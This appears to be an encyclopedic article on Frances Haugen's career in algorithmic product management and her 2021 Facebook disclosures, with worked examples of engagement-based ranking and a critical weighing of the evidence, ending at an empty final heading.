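# Frances Haugen: from algorithmic product manager to Facebook whistleblower

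## Education and work on ranking algorithms, 2002 to 2019

Frances Haugen is an American engineer and product manager. In 2021 she gave tens of thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and The Wall Street Journal, and then testified publicly that the company put profit ahead of its users' safety. By then she had spent most of fifteen years working on products that rank what people see when they search or scroll, and much of her criticism of Facebook concerns how its ranking software works.

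### How engagement-based ranking works

A ranking algorithm is a program that scores items, such as search results or posts, and orders them for each user. Engineers build it, and a product manager decides what it should do and sets the engineers' priorities. In a 2023 WBUR radio interview, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer*, Haugen described the search version of this job as deciding which websites to give someone, what they should look like, and when to show them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, calls her specialty "algorithmic product management" in its biographical page, *Frances Haugen*. By her account, Facebook's recruiters kept writing to her because few people did this work in the 2010s.

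Search has one big advantage over a social media feed: the user has asked for something, so there is a standard to judge the results by. Someone who opens a feed has typed nothing. The program still has to choose, and from an enormous pool. Haugen, citing a 2018 paper under Mark Zuckerberg's name, told WBUR that Facebook considers 100,000 or more items each time a user opens the app. Something has to stand in for the missing question, and the usual stand-in is a guess about how the user will react. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely a user is to click, like, comment on or share them. In outline:

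1. For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will take each action.
2. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that sets how much the action counts.
3. It adds up the results, so that score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment), and so on for every action.
4. It sorts the posts by score, highest first.

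This example uses invented numbers and only two actions. Post A is a pleasant photograph that many people like but hardly anyone discusses, while Post B starts arguments.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, both weights 1 | Score, comments weighted 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Post B | 5% | 4% | 0.09 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, A easily outscores B. With comments weighted 15, B scores nearly twice as high as A. The posts tie when a comment counts for exactly five likes. Both columns use the same posts and the same predictions about the user, and differ only in the weight given to comments.

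Product managers help decide how many likes a comment is worth. A model can learn from data how likely a comment is, but not how much to value it. A company can tune the number through experiments, but someone still has to decide what the experiments should improve, such as comments, time on the site, or whether people come back next month. Facebook made this kind of decision in 2018, when it changed its News Feed to give more weight to comments and reshares. Real feeds predict many more than two actions and add filters for spam and banned material, but the weighted sum is the part most relevant to Haugen's career.

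### Olin College and the first years at Google

Haugen grew up in Iowa City, finished high school there in 2002 and entered the founding class of the Franklin W. Olin College of Engineering in Needham, Massachusetts. Olin College's *Frances Haugen ’06 tells Olin, “How we treat each other matters”* (2022) confirms that she earned a degree in electrical and computer engineering in 2006. Olin College (2006) reported in its summer newsletter that 64 students, 33 men and 31 women, graduated at its first commencement.

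In her senior year, 2005 to 2006, she chose two topics for independent research: "privacy and productivity" and "dynamic social network analysis", the study of how webs of relationships change over time. Facebook was then still mainly a site for students. In *The education of Frances Haugen* (2021), a Washington Post profile reprinted by The Nation Thailand, Mark Somerville, the professor who supervised the project, was struck, looking back, by how many of her later themes were already there. His judgement should be treated somewhat cautiously because he made it fifteen years later, in the week after her Senate testimony, but the project titles are harder to dispute.

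Olin College was new and had no accreditation when Haugen graduated, a drawback she says she hadn't considered at eighteen. She told WBUR that she got exactly one job offer, from Google, because Google was willing to be flexible. Olin reported better results at the time, with graduates heading to IBM, Raytheon, Stanford and Harvard Business School. The two accounts can both be true. ABET, the engineering accreditor, does not accredit a programme until the college has conferred degrees, so the whole class graduated from unaccredited programmes, and some employers evidently cared less about that than others.

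The best record of her next job is a newspaper interview from ten years before the disclosures, when nobody had a reason to fit her career to a later story. In *Iowa City native Frances Haugen credits grade school enrichment program for success*, DeWitte (2011) wrote for The Gazette of Cedar Rapids that Google hired Haugen straight from college on a professor's recommendation. She began in the reporting side of Google Ads, which shows advertisers how their campaigns are doing, and said the work forced her to learn better ways of communicating with numbers. (The article gives her age as 26 in August 2011, and the Washington Post profile gives it as 37 in October 2021. Both fit a birth in 1984.)

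From there she moved to Google Book Search, where she helped launch a book reader for mobile devices. "We beat Amazon to the iPhone," she told DeWitte. She also worked on the settlement of the class action that followed Google's plan to put the contents of books on the web. She thought the project was worthwhile regardless of the lawsuit's outcome, because it helped people who read languages other than English and don't find the same richness of material online.

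Haugen says she is proudest of a piece of Google work that reflects the same concern. A search engine searches an index, a stored collection with limited room, rather than the live web. Haugen compared the index for WBUR to a library with only so many shelves. In her analogy, Google had been shelving whole books, although some pages are worth far more than others. She worked out from the data how to pick individual pages, which freed space for a wider range of content and languages. This selection happens before ranking and matters for the same reason, because a page outside the index cannot appear in the results, however well it would have scored. Haugen gave no date for this work, but it may belong to her later years at the company, since the 2011 article covers ads, Books and Google+ and does not mention it.

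### Harvard and Secret Agent Cupid

According to *BOOK REVIEW*, Wunsch's (2025) summary of Haugen's memoir, Harvard Business School admitted her after Olin on condition that she first work for at least two years. She worked for three and started in the autumn of 2009, with Google paying her tuition. She had the degree by 2011, and told DeWitte that most of her peers would not have wanted the chance because they were interested in technology.

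At Harvard, Haugen met Justin McLeod, who later ran the dating app Hinge. She was an early technical co-founder of Secret Agent Cupid, the app that became Hinge, but later accounts somewhat exaggerate this episode, and other people built the version that made Hinge famous. Brewster (2022), in *Hinge CEO Justin McLeod nearly lost his soulmate*, described the 2011 version as an app inside Facebook that used people's contacts there to match those with friends in common. McLeod designed it with Haugen "in its earliest stages", and she is no longer involved. When the Washington news site DCist covered Hinge's launch party in February 2013, it named two developers, McLeod and Bennett Richardson. McLeod told Brewster that he rebuilt the product in 2015 with "a new codebase, everything all from scratch".

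### Google+ and the ranking patent

Haugen went back to Google in 2011 to work on Google+, its competitor to Facebook. Google+ launched on 28 June of that year and had 25 million users within four weeks. It was built around circles, which were groups of contacts such as family or co-workers, and users chose which circles could see each post. Haugen gave DeWitte the example of sharing Friday night's photos with friends but not with your mother.

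Two colleagues later described her work on that team to the Washington Post. Chris Messina, a product designer best known for inventing the Twitter hashtag, said that she wanted stronger privacy protections and resisted adding social features just to catch up with Facebook. Natalia Villalobos said that Haugen helped her write two patents on connecting members of a community and pushed her to think bigger about what social products could be. Both spoke after Haugen had become famous, and both plainly liked her, but Messina's recollection is specific and consistent with what she praised about circles in 2011.

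Haugen worked on search for Google+. *Frances Haugen*, a speaker biography from the technical publisher O'Reilly, credits her with founding the Google+ Search team and co-founding Google's search team in Boston. It also credits her with the first search product at Google that did not rank results by "Quality". The product sorted them by time, with light spam filtering.

Haugen and a colleague, Daniel Crichton, are the inventors of a patent from the same period, US 8,825,644, "Adjusting a ranking of search results". Google filed a provisional application in October 2011 and the full application in September 2012. In March 2016 it obtained a continuation, a follow-on patent based on the earlier application. The continuation, *Adjusting a ranking of search results* (Crichton and Haugen, 2016), starts from the observation that two people who enter the same search on a social network may need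 different results. A newcomer needs people to connect with, while someone with hundreds of contacts is more likely to want a particular person's profile.

In their worked example, two users each type the letter J. The search engine finds two results, one for making a new connection and one for a profile page.

1. The search engine scores each result for relevance to the query, ignoring who is asking. The connection result gets 2 and the profile page gets 1.
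2. The system gives each user a "maturity score", which measures how established the person is on the network. It starts at zero, rises by one if the user has more than a hundred connections, and rises by one more if the user's profile is over three months old.
3. A set of instructions, which the inventors call a policy, turns maturity into a "utility score" for each type of result. For a connection result, utility is 1 divided by maturity. For a profile page, utility equals maturity.
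4. The system adds utility to relevance and sorts again.

| | Connection result | Profile page | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 connections, profile over three months old (maturity 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Connection result |
| More than 100 connections, profile over three months old (maturity 2) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Profile page |

The arithmetic is rough, because the formula for connection results would divide by zero for a brand-new user with few contacts, whose maturity is zero. A working system would have to handle that case. The patent is also not proof that Google ever used the method.

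The numbers in the example come from a policy that people write in advance, not from predictions of what a user will click. The policy is meant to produce particular results, such as newcomers making connections and established members looking at profiles. Crichton and Haugen openly describe adjusting the results "to promote the goals of the policy". A feed that ranks posts by predicted likes and comments has goals too, but they are easier to miss because they are contained in the weights. The inventors also list uses beyond search, including a social network's "activity stream", a feed of what other users have been doing.

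### Yelp and Pinterest

Wunsch says Haugen spent seven and a half years at Google, which fits the other dates if counted from 2006. Her time there would then have ended around the start of 2014, the year a serious illness put her in intensive care and kept her out of work for about fifteen months. Wunsch's sentence seems to count from Haugen's return from Harvard, but that can't be right, because she was at Yelp by 2015.

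Yelp, the site for reviews of restaurants and other local businesses, hired her in 2015 as a product manager to improve search with image recognition. The Washington Post profile describes her project as the company's first in computer vision. It was probably the photo classifier presented that October in *How We Use Deep Learning to Classify Business Photos at Yelp* (Wei-Hong C., 2015), or something close to it, although the post credits its engineers and does not mention Haugen. The engineers trained neural networks to sort restaurant photos into a few classes, such as food, drink, menu, inside and outside, using labelled examples from captions, boxes that users had ticked when uploading, and paid crowdworkers. On a test set of 2,500 photos, the labels the system assigned were right 94% of the time (its precision), and it caught 70% of the photos that should have received a label (its recall).

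Yelp chose each business's cover photos with a scoring system that drew on user feedback, so a noodle restaurant's page could end up showing nothing but ramen. Each photo scored well, but together they gave visitors very little information about the restaurant. Once the classifier could distinguish food from everything else, Yelp reserved some of the places for the best-scoring photos of other things. Wei-Hong C. reports that visitors in a controlled test preferred the mixed page and interacted with photos substantially more. Scoring items one at a time tends to produce this monotony. Yelp fixed it with a rule about the whole page, and tuning the individual scores would not obviously have achieved the same result.

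After about a year Haugen left for a better-paid job at Pinterest, where users collect and browse images. It was her first job on a feed of the kind she would later criticise. She worked on ranking for the Home Feed, the stream of images users see when they open Pinterest, and for Related Pins, the suggestions shown with an image. The O'Reilly biography dates from her time there and describes her task as "driving immediate user engagement without harming the long-term health" of Pinterest's content. One line in a promotional biography is thin evidence, but it does show that she was treating engagement as something that could damage a product before she had worked at Facebook or had any quarrel with it.

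At the Senate hearing in October 2021, Haugen said that working on Pinterest's skin-tone filters had informed her concern about how algorithms can discriminate against minorities. A Pinterest spokeswoman, Charlotte Fuller, confirmed to the Washington Post that the company had invested in skin-tone ranges and in searches by hair pattern.

In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she said that having worked at four big technology companies, she could compare how each one dealt with its problems. Her work on a search index and a time-ordered search product at Google, and on a ranked feed at Pinterest, gives the comparison substance, though she did not leave every company happily. Wunsch relates that she quit Pinterest after an unfavourable performance review. She then worked briefly at a startup before joining Facebook in June 2019.

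## Civic integrity work at Facebook, 2019 to 2021

Civic integrity was Facebook's name for its work on elections, political misinformation and related harms, and for the team that did this work until December 2020. According to an internal notice from February 2020, the team's mission was to strengthen societies by keeping the company's platforms "safe and trusted for civic engagement". In the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen went through that notice and many other internal documents with investigators and explained her job in unusual detail.

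### Changing how posts spread

The work overlaps with content moderation, in which a company removes individual posts and accounts that break its rules. Civic integrity staff removed posts and accounts too, but they also changed the product so that harmful posts would reach fewer people. At the October 2021 hearing printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Haugen called removals, such as deleting a post or banning a user, hard interventions and product changes soft ones. Making people open a link before they can reshare it is a soft intervention, because no post is removed and people can still share the link.

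Facebook groups illustrate why takedowns alone fall short. By Haugen's account, a user invited to a group could receive its posts for 30 days without accepting the invitation, and reacting to one of those posts counted as following the group. Someone with several accounts could send thousands of invitations a day. If Facebook removed a group for violence, the same administrators could open a new one under the same name with a clean record. Engineers can limit the invitations, rather than rely only on moderators to remove each new group.

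Haugen sat in the weekly review meeting where staff discussed aggressive action against these re-created groups. She says they judged it unfeasible because it would slightly slow the growth of new groups. (She told the investigators that Facebook may have done something about it later, but she had only heard this from a reporter.)

Samidh Chakrabarti, who led civic integrity, later published questions for deciding when a company is responsible for a harm. In Haugen's summary, the questions are whether the same problem would have arisen over email or on a paid subscription service. If not, the product's design probably contributed to the harm.

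### The civic misinformation team

Haugen told TIME (*Inside Frances Haugen's Decision to Take on Facebook*) that when a Facebook recruiter contacted her in 2018, she said she would join only to work on misinformation, because she had lost a close friend to online conspiracy theories. She started in June 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation. The team she joined had 200 people, according to Fortune (2021), but her own part of it was much smaller and badly equipped.

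Haugen's first assignment was to help tackle misinformation in places where Facebook had no outside fact-checkers. Everyone in the group was a new hire, and she lacked the data scientists she needed. She recalls telling the engineering manager that this was the wrong team for the job, and he told her not to be so negative. By her account, a reorganisation in February 2020, just after the Iowa caucuses, moved her engineers to a different manager because the first had no background in data or AI. She also found little interest elsewhere in the company, and told the New Statesman that describing her work to colleagues was like "talking to the void".

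Facebook soon moved the whole group from international misinformation to the 2020 US election. Her main project there grew out of Facebook's discovery in October 2019 of a Russian operation sending tailored falsehoods to police officers and to environmental, gay and African-American activists. Haugen calls this narrowcast misinformation. Each post reaches too few people to stand out, and Facebook's fact-checking concentrated on posts that went viral. She believed that narrowcast misinformation was two to three times larger in total than the viral kind, and said that the company had known about the problem for about four years without assigning anyone to it.

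Finding it means dividing users into communities, which is delicate, since people may object to the labels. The system that Haugen helped design worked roughly like this:

1. A program looks at which groups and pages people belong to and interact with, and sorts users with similar patterns into segments.
2. Each segment gets an ID number instead of a description such as "middle-class women in the Midwest".
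3. Analysts check whether a given harm is spread evenly across the segments or concentrated in a few.

Haugen argued that every harm has initiators and targets, and that neither is random. Colleagues later tested the segments on voter suppression and found that most of the offending posts in US groups over two months came from groups associated with two of the segments. Haugen told the investigators she felt vindicated.

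### Countries and languages the team could not cover

Haugen says she was worried about India within two weeks of joining Facebook. Many people there were new to the internet and, according to research she read at the company, did not consider that something online might be false. Facebook spent 3.2 million hours on misinformation in 2020, but only 13% of that time, about 416,000 hours, went to content from outside the United States, according to TIME, which cited The Wall Street Journal's reporting on her documents.

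At the Senate hearing, Haugen said that about 87% of misinformation spending went on English, although only about 9% of users speak it. This is probably the same statistic as the 13% figure, since the two add up to 100, but the original divides the work by country and she divided it by language. An English post from India would count towards her 87% but the original's 13%. The effort is lopsided either way, though the 13% figure is safer to use.

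Facebook relied on classifiers, programs trained to recognise a category such as hate speech, and a classifier built for English is of little use in Amharic. Haugen testified that Ethiopia had six languages and that Facebook's integrity systems supported two of them. She prefers soft interventions, such as limits on group invitations, largely because they work in any language. Facebook told TIME that it had dedicated teams working on at-risk countries before, during and after the US election, and that it had invested in safety in Ethiopia for more than two years. Haugen gave the company some credit for the Ethiopian measures but said they came too late.

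Haugen attributes the imbalance to the United States' ability to regulate Facebook, which most other countries lacked. She told the House investigators she had once heard in a meeting that civic integrity's budget came out of the antitrust budget, because executives feared that a badly handled election could get the company broken up. She said she had no document to support this rumour.

Haugen's last job at Facebook was in counter-espionage, in its threat intelligence organisation, where several of her colleagues were former FBI staff. The team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about at any time. Haugen testified that even a basic detection program would probably have found many more, and that understaffing implicitly discouraged people from building better detectors. She also joined a working group on networks of people who used their real names and worked together to get around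 Facebook's safety rules. Existing policy mostly covered fake accounts, and the group was still trying to close this gap when she left.

### The end of the civic integrity team

Facebook broke up its civic integrity team a month after the November 2020 election. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reported, based on internal memos sent on 2 December, that roughly 300 employees would join teams in Central Integrity, a bigger organisation under Facebook vice president Guy Rosen. Chakrabarti was on leave, and his colleagues expected him to look for a new role when he returned.

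Haugen says Facebook dissolved the civic integrity team, which she told the Senate felt like a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal to keep the election safe. According to the Washington Post profile in The Nation Thailand, Rosen said the company had "integrated" the team into a larger one so that its election work could help with other problems, including health. The two sides largely agree about where people went, but disagree about whether the work survived the move. Haugen told the House investigators that civic integrity "got folded under" a larger integrity organisation, which took in the vast majority of its staff.

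The team lost its leader, Chakrabarti, and some of its identity. He had asked his staff to take an oath to put the public good ahead of Facebook's private interest. Five former employees described this "civic oath" for a TIME cover story that the blog American Power (2021) reposted. According to TIME's later profile, Haugen and many of her former colleagues felt betrayed.

Haugen also saw a practical problem with Chakrabarti's absence. Facebook had scheduled performance reviews for 4 to 8 January 2021, the week of the attack on the US Capitol, and some staff would have ignored everything else to write them. She was not sure who would have had the authority to pull people off that task, and guessed it was Rosen. She was not in the relevant meetings that week, so this is conjecture. Another document she supplied suggests that some staff were doing crisis work from 4 January, and Fortune (2021)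 reported that Facebook kept its election war room open until after the inauguration, although it had dropped many other safeguards by mid-December.

Haugen's evidence that colleagues lost faith comes from a group of seven product and programme managers, about three-quarters of them from civic integrity. She testified that all seven left within the same six weeks, about six months after the reorganisation, either for other parts of Facebook or for good. The sample is small and includes Haugen herself, who left most immediately because of a rule about remote work.

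Some of the complaints predated the break-up. In a Wall Street Journal article reposted by the speakers' agency WWSG, former staff member Sahar Massachi recalled that Katie Harbath, of Facebook's policy team, was "the face of the people who told us 'no'". The policy team often rejected changes proposed by integrity staff, who felt it put business and politics ahead of risks to users. Facebook responded that it had invested billions of dollars and hired tens of thousands of people to prevent such harms.

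Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) places Haugen's case in a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter, in which a company eliminates a safety team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Facebook's election work fits this pattern fairly well. According to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*, the core 2020 election team included more than 300 people from across the company, and by the 2022 midterms about 60 people focused mainly on elections. The comparison is a bit unfair, since midterms are smaller and other employees still spent part of their time on elections. Still, while Rosen's word describes where the staff went in December 2020, Haugen's seems closer to what became of their election work.

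### From first contact to departure

Haugen told the Senate that she realised Facebook needed outside help when it disbanded its civic integrity team. She got in touch with Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal, the same day. In a conversation with Horwitz transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year On* (Hendrix, 2022), she says first that she reached out to him and a little later that he reached out to her. Most likely he had already written to her and she chose that day to answer. She looked into him beforehand, and his reporting on Facebook in India persuaded her to talk.

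Soon afterwards, Haugen told her friend Leslie Fine, a startup adviser, that she wasn't sure she was having the impact she had come for, a remark Fine understood only later.

Little happened for the next few months. Haugen had a new boss and had to rebuild her credibility, and Horwitz grew frustrated by her long silences. She had reason to be nervous, because she was working in counter-espionage while messaging a reporter. Before she took the job, friends in security had told her to assume that foreign governments had compromised all her devices. She says she nearly abandoned the project several times.

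In March 2021 Haugen moved to Puerto Rico, partly because warm weather eased the nerve pain left by her illness. That spring she approached John Tye, a founder of Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that gives whistleblowers free legal help. Tye agreed to represent her and help protect her anonymity. Facebook's human resources department then told her that employees could not work from a US territory, which left her about a month to move back or resign. She resigned, and Horwitz flew to the island.

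Haugen seems to have collected most of the documents in those last weeks. She searched Workplace, Facebook's internal network, and photographed what she found. She followed the careers of integrity colleagues she admired, many of whom had left in frustration, and gathered their slide decks, research briefs and policy proposals. She told the House investigators that she photographed one document, a training guide for crisis staff, on 16 May. Some of the documents had nothing to do with her job, including a 2014 slideshow that Instagram's leaders had prepared for Mark Zuckerberg. More or less every morning, she expected the company to catch her, and both she and Horwitz were baffled that it didn't. According to Harvard Magazine (2024), the Journal had screenshots of more than 20,000 documents, most of them from Haugen. That figure probably counts pages or images, since other accounts refer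 to tens of thousands of pages.

Horwitz says he never asked Haugen to take anything, which the Journal would have considered improper, but he admits he was pushing her. Haugen says his questions taught her what the public needed to know. The collection therefore reflects a reporter's sense of what mattered as well as her own, and is not a random sample of Facebook's files.

Haugen left Facebook in May. Horwitz had told her that publication would take a month or six weeks, but it took four months. He remembered her deciding early to go public under her own name, but she said she had not fully decided until August. Her lawyers had warned her that Facebook would work out who she was and expose her anyway. She discussed the risks with Fine that summer, worried about her career and about reprisals against her family and former colleagues.

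Haugen later had doubts about her choice of lawyers. She told Horwitz that Whistleblower Aid did vital work for national security whistleblowers but was not necessarily a good fit for her, and that she had known too little to compare firms. She got no media training until five days before she filmed her *60 Minutes* interview, and the programme published cover letters from her SEC complaints without her permission. She did not break with the organisation straight away, and its chief executive, Libby Liu, was still with her at the House interview in December 2021.

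### The memoir, *Broken Code* and the film

Haugen's memoir, *The Power of One*, and Horwitz's book, *Broken Code*, both came out in 2023 and present their partnership differently. Haugen writes that "Jeff", evidently Horwitz, was her most consistent friend in the nine months before the Senate hearing, and calls him "my rock". Horwitz is more businesslike. In a passage from Goodreads' *Broken Code Quotes*, he mentions having discussed the reporting with Haugen in Puerto Rico while explaining which articles he worked on himself. Part of the difference is professional, since a reporter isn't supposed to take a source's side. He told her at their 2022 event that he cared what happened to her but could not root for her as an advocate, and both agreed that their relationship had become tense.

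Aaron Sorkin's film *The Social Reckoning*, released in October 2026, takes more liberties. In *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, Haugen told Cadwalladr (2026) that it was "inspired by" her story, not based on it. The film closely links the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 to her disclosures, but she came forward about nine months later. Her first contact with Horwitz came five weeks before the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. She was still at Facebook in the months after the attack, though, and could photograph what her colleagues wrote about it. The film also compresses events, though Haugen conceded that the real ones were fairly compressed too. She said she probably got at least half of her material out of the company in a couple of weeks.

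## Whistleblowing: the 2021 disclosures and the disputes over them

Haugen gave documents from Facebook to The Wall Street Journal. Her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid also used them in complaints to the SEC and sent redacted copies to Congress. US law protected her fairly well for the disclosures to the SEC and Congress, but hardly at all for those to the Journal.

### Complaints to the SEC and leaks to a newspaper

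By early October 2021, Whistleblower Aid had filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. The SEC polices what listed companies tell investors but cannot punish a company merely for running a harmful feed, so Whistleblower Aid compared Facebook's public statements with its internal records to argue that the company had misled shareholders. One complaint concerned Facebook's part in spreading election misinformation before the attack on the Capitol, and another concerned XCheck, a programme that shielded prominent users from normal enforcement of the rules. Whistleblower Aid filed two more in February 2022, on climate and COVID-19 misinformation.

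Federal law protects people who make reports like these. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids employers to retaliate against people who report suspected securities violations to the SEC. It also entitles those people to 10% to 30% of the money collected if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to block such reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who take evidence of fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor.

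Neither law protects disclosures to newspapers. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court covering California ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper. The First Amendment gave the Journal strong protection for publishing, but it restrains the government and does not release an employee from a contract with a private company. Haugen had also resigned by then, so rules against firing her were of little use. Her main legal risk was a lawsuit over the copies she gave the Journal, which she did not remove by also reporting to the SEC.

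Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee hearing, promised to do anything he could to stop retaliation or legal action against Haugen. This political support was useful but did not give her immunity. Senator John Thune said that the PACT Act, a bill he had co-sponsored, would explore a federal whistleblower programme for employees of big technology companies. Existing law offered them no such programme unless they could describe the problem as fraud or another recognised offence.

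The Journal began publishing the Facebook Files on 13 September 2021 with a story about XCheck, followed over the next two days by stories about Instagram and the News Feed. It did not name its source. On 30 September Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, told senators that the Instagram research was "not a bombshell". Haugen identified herself on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified two days later. From 22 October a group of news organisations published the Facebook Papers, using the redacted copies her lawyers had prepared for Congress. Facebook renamed itself Meta on 28 October.

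### Haugen's case

Her written statement and her answers to the senators amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Engagement-based ranking spreads harmful material.
2. Facebook's own research showed that its products were doing harm.
3. Facebook knew of fixes that would have cost it some growth.
4. It declined them, and misled the public and investors about the harm.

Haugen told the senators that she didn't think Facebook had ever set out to make a destructive platform. She blamed the way the company was organised. The teams responsible for growth worked apart from the teams responsible for harm, and new growth projects regularly undid hard-won safety measures. She still held Mark Zuckerberg responsible, because he controlled over 55% of the voting shares and, she said, letting metrics make the decisions was a choice.

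### Meaningful social interactions

The best test of the first premise is the change Facebook made to its News Feed in January 2018. Users had been commenting less and posting less of their own material, so the company made meaningful social interactions a main goal of the ranking. According to internal documents described by the Journal, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the two people were connected.

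With comments worth 30 points each, the argument-starting post in the earlier invented example would score 1.25 and the pleasant photograph 0.50. The real weights were therefore more lopsided than the invented ones.

An angry reaction earned a post the same five points as a heart. Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were more likely to be toxic, false or low quality, and the company cut that reaction's weight to zero after about three years. Its researchers also reported that political parties were adapting to the new feed. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, but one would also expect the weights to encourage negative posts.

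Zuckerberg replied in a post on the day of the Senate hearing. He said Facebook had made the change to show people more from friends and family and fewer viral videos, knowing that they would spend less time on the site. He also argued that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content, so the company had no reason to promote it. The point about time counts against the crudest version of Haugen's case, but Facebook also wanted more comments and original posts, which had been falling and which the new weights rewarded.

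Later experimental evidence is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta during the 2020 election, switched a random sample of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months, and published the results in *Science* in 2023. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. This counts against the claim that ranking tears democracies apart. It is weaker evidence about the Polish party, because everyone else's feed stayed the same and publishers had no reason to change what they posted. Facebook also had emergency election safeguards in place for part of the experiment.

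The same feed provides the clearest evidence for the third premise. A post's score depended partly on how many comments and reactions Facebook predicted it would get further down a chain of reshares. Staff found that this part of the score favoured misinformation, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed it for civic and health posts. In April 2020 an employee recorded Zuckerberg's view that the company would not extend the fix if there was a material trade-off with meaningful social interactions. So Facebook knew of a fix and measured how much it would lower the metric the company was trying to raise. But "declined" is a little too strong, since Facebook had adopted the fix for two sensitive subjects, and in August 2021 it announced that it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts more widely.

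Haugen gave the senators a second example, the election safeguards that Facebook relaxed after November 2020 and restored on 6 January. She said the company relaxed them because it "wanted that growth back", which is her inference, though the changes themselves are on record.

### The Instagram research

The Instagram findings drew the most attention, and people have repeated them the least precisely. The Journal quoted a 2019 slide in which Facebook researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. It also reported that among teenage users with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced those thoughts to Instagram.

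The research included interviews and diary studies with about 40 teenagers, a survey of roughly 2,500 in the United States and Britain, and larger surveys of users. In the work behind the "one in three" slide, researchers first asked people whether they had recently experienced a problem, such as loneliness or dissatisfaction with their bodies. Only those who said yes were asked whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. The one in three is therefore a share of girls who already had body image problems, as Facebook pointed out in its rebuttal of 26 September 2021. The company added that on every issue it asked about except body image, 11 of the 12, more of the girls who struggled said that Instagram helped than said it hurt.

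The denominator matters even more for suicidal thoughts. If one teenager in ten reports having them and 13% of those blame Instagram, that is 1.3% of all teenagers, close to the 1% or so that Facebook gave for its whole sample. One per cent of Instagram's teenage users is still a great many people, but Senator Amy Klobuchar cited a different finding at the hearing. She said that over 13% of teen girls reported that Instagram made their thoughts of suicide worse, and did not say which girls had answered the question. Senator Marsha Blackburn was more careful, reading out that 66% of teen girls on Instagram experienced negative social comparison and that 52% of those girls blamed images related to beauty. If both numbers come from the same survey, that is about a third of all the girls.

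Facebook also objected that some of the studies were small and that none was designed to show cause and effect. Independent psychologists largely agreed with the second point. Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that most teenagers will say yes if you ask whether social media harms them, while studies that connect their use to objective measures find little or no link. Laurence Steinberg of Temple University argued in The New York Times that nobody knew whether Instagram harmed girls, because unhappy girls may simply use it more. The small samples are a lesser problem. The Journal reported that in 2021 Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers with data on what they had viewed, but asking more people what they think causes harm still only measures their opinions.

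Some of the internal evidence came from tests rather than opinion. Haugen testified that Facebook staff had recreated a new user's path from healthy recipes to posts promoting anorexia, and had confirmed that the recommendations lead there. Blumenthal's office had done something similar with a fake teenage account. Such tests directly support the first premise because they show what the software recommends, but they do not measure how many users fall ill.

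Haugen sometimes went further than the research did. She said that 5% to 6% of 14-year-olds admitted to "problematic use", which Facebook defined as use that people felt unable to control and that materially harmed their health, sleep or schoolwork. She may be right, but she was guessing when she said the true share was probably far higher.

Better evidence about causation came out only later, from a source other than Haugen. In court filings unsealed in November 2025, lawyers suing Meta described Project Mercury, a study from around 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had ended the project because the method was flawed, and that participants' existing beliefs about the company had influenced the results. This objection has some force, since participants knew they had stopped using Facebook. Still, the study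 compared them with people who kept using it, which the leaked surveys could not do.

### Safety spending and public statements

The fourth premise combines a charge of neglect with a charge of deception. The best-documented finding on neglect is that 13% of misinformation work went to content from outside the United States. Haugen told the senators that the company seemed to invest more in users who make it more money, and Klobuchar cited advertising revenue of $51.58 per user in the US and Canada in a single quarter. Facebook answered that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on it. The two sides were measuring different things, since Facebook's total could have been badly distributed and the 13% share doesn't show how much money would have been enough.

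The SEC is concerned with deception, since putting profit ahead of safety is not in itself securities fraud. Facebook's hate speech figures are a good test of whether it was deceptive. The company regularly published how much of the hate speech it removed had been found by its systems before any user reported it. By 2021, that share was about 97%. Staff estimated internally that the company was acting on perhaps 3% to 5% of all the hate speech on the platform, and on 0.6% of the content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. Both sets of figures can be true because the published one leaves out everything the company missed, but a reader could easily take it for a measure of how much hate speech Facebook catches.

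Facebook's Guy Rosen replied that people should focus on prevalence, the share of what users see that is hate speech. He said it was about 0.05% of views, down by almost half over the previous three quarters. That is a sensible measure, arguably better than either of the others, but the 97% figure is still misleading to someone who sees it alone.

In 2021 Facebook told its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, that it used XCheck for only a small number of decisions. But according to internal documents, the programme included at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board later said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming with it.

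### Her seniority and the choice of documents

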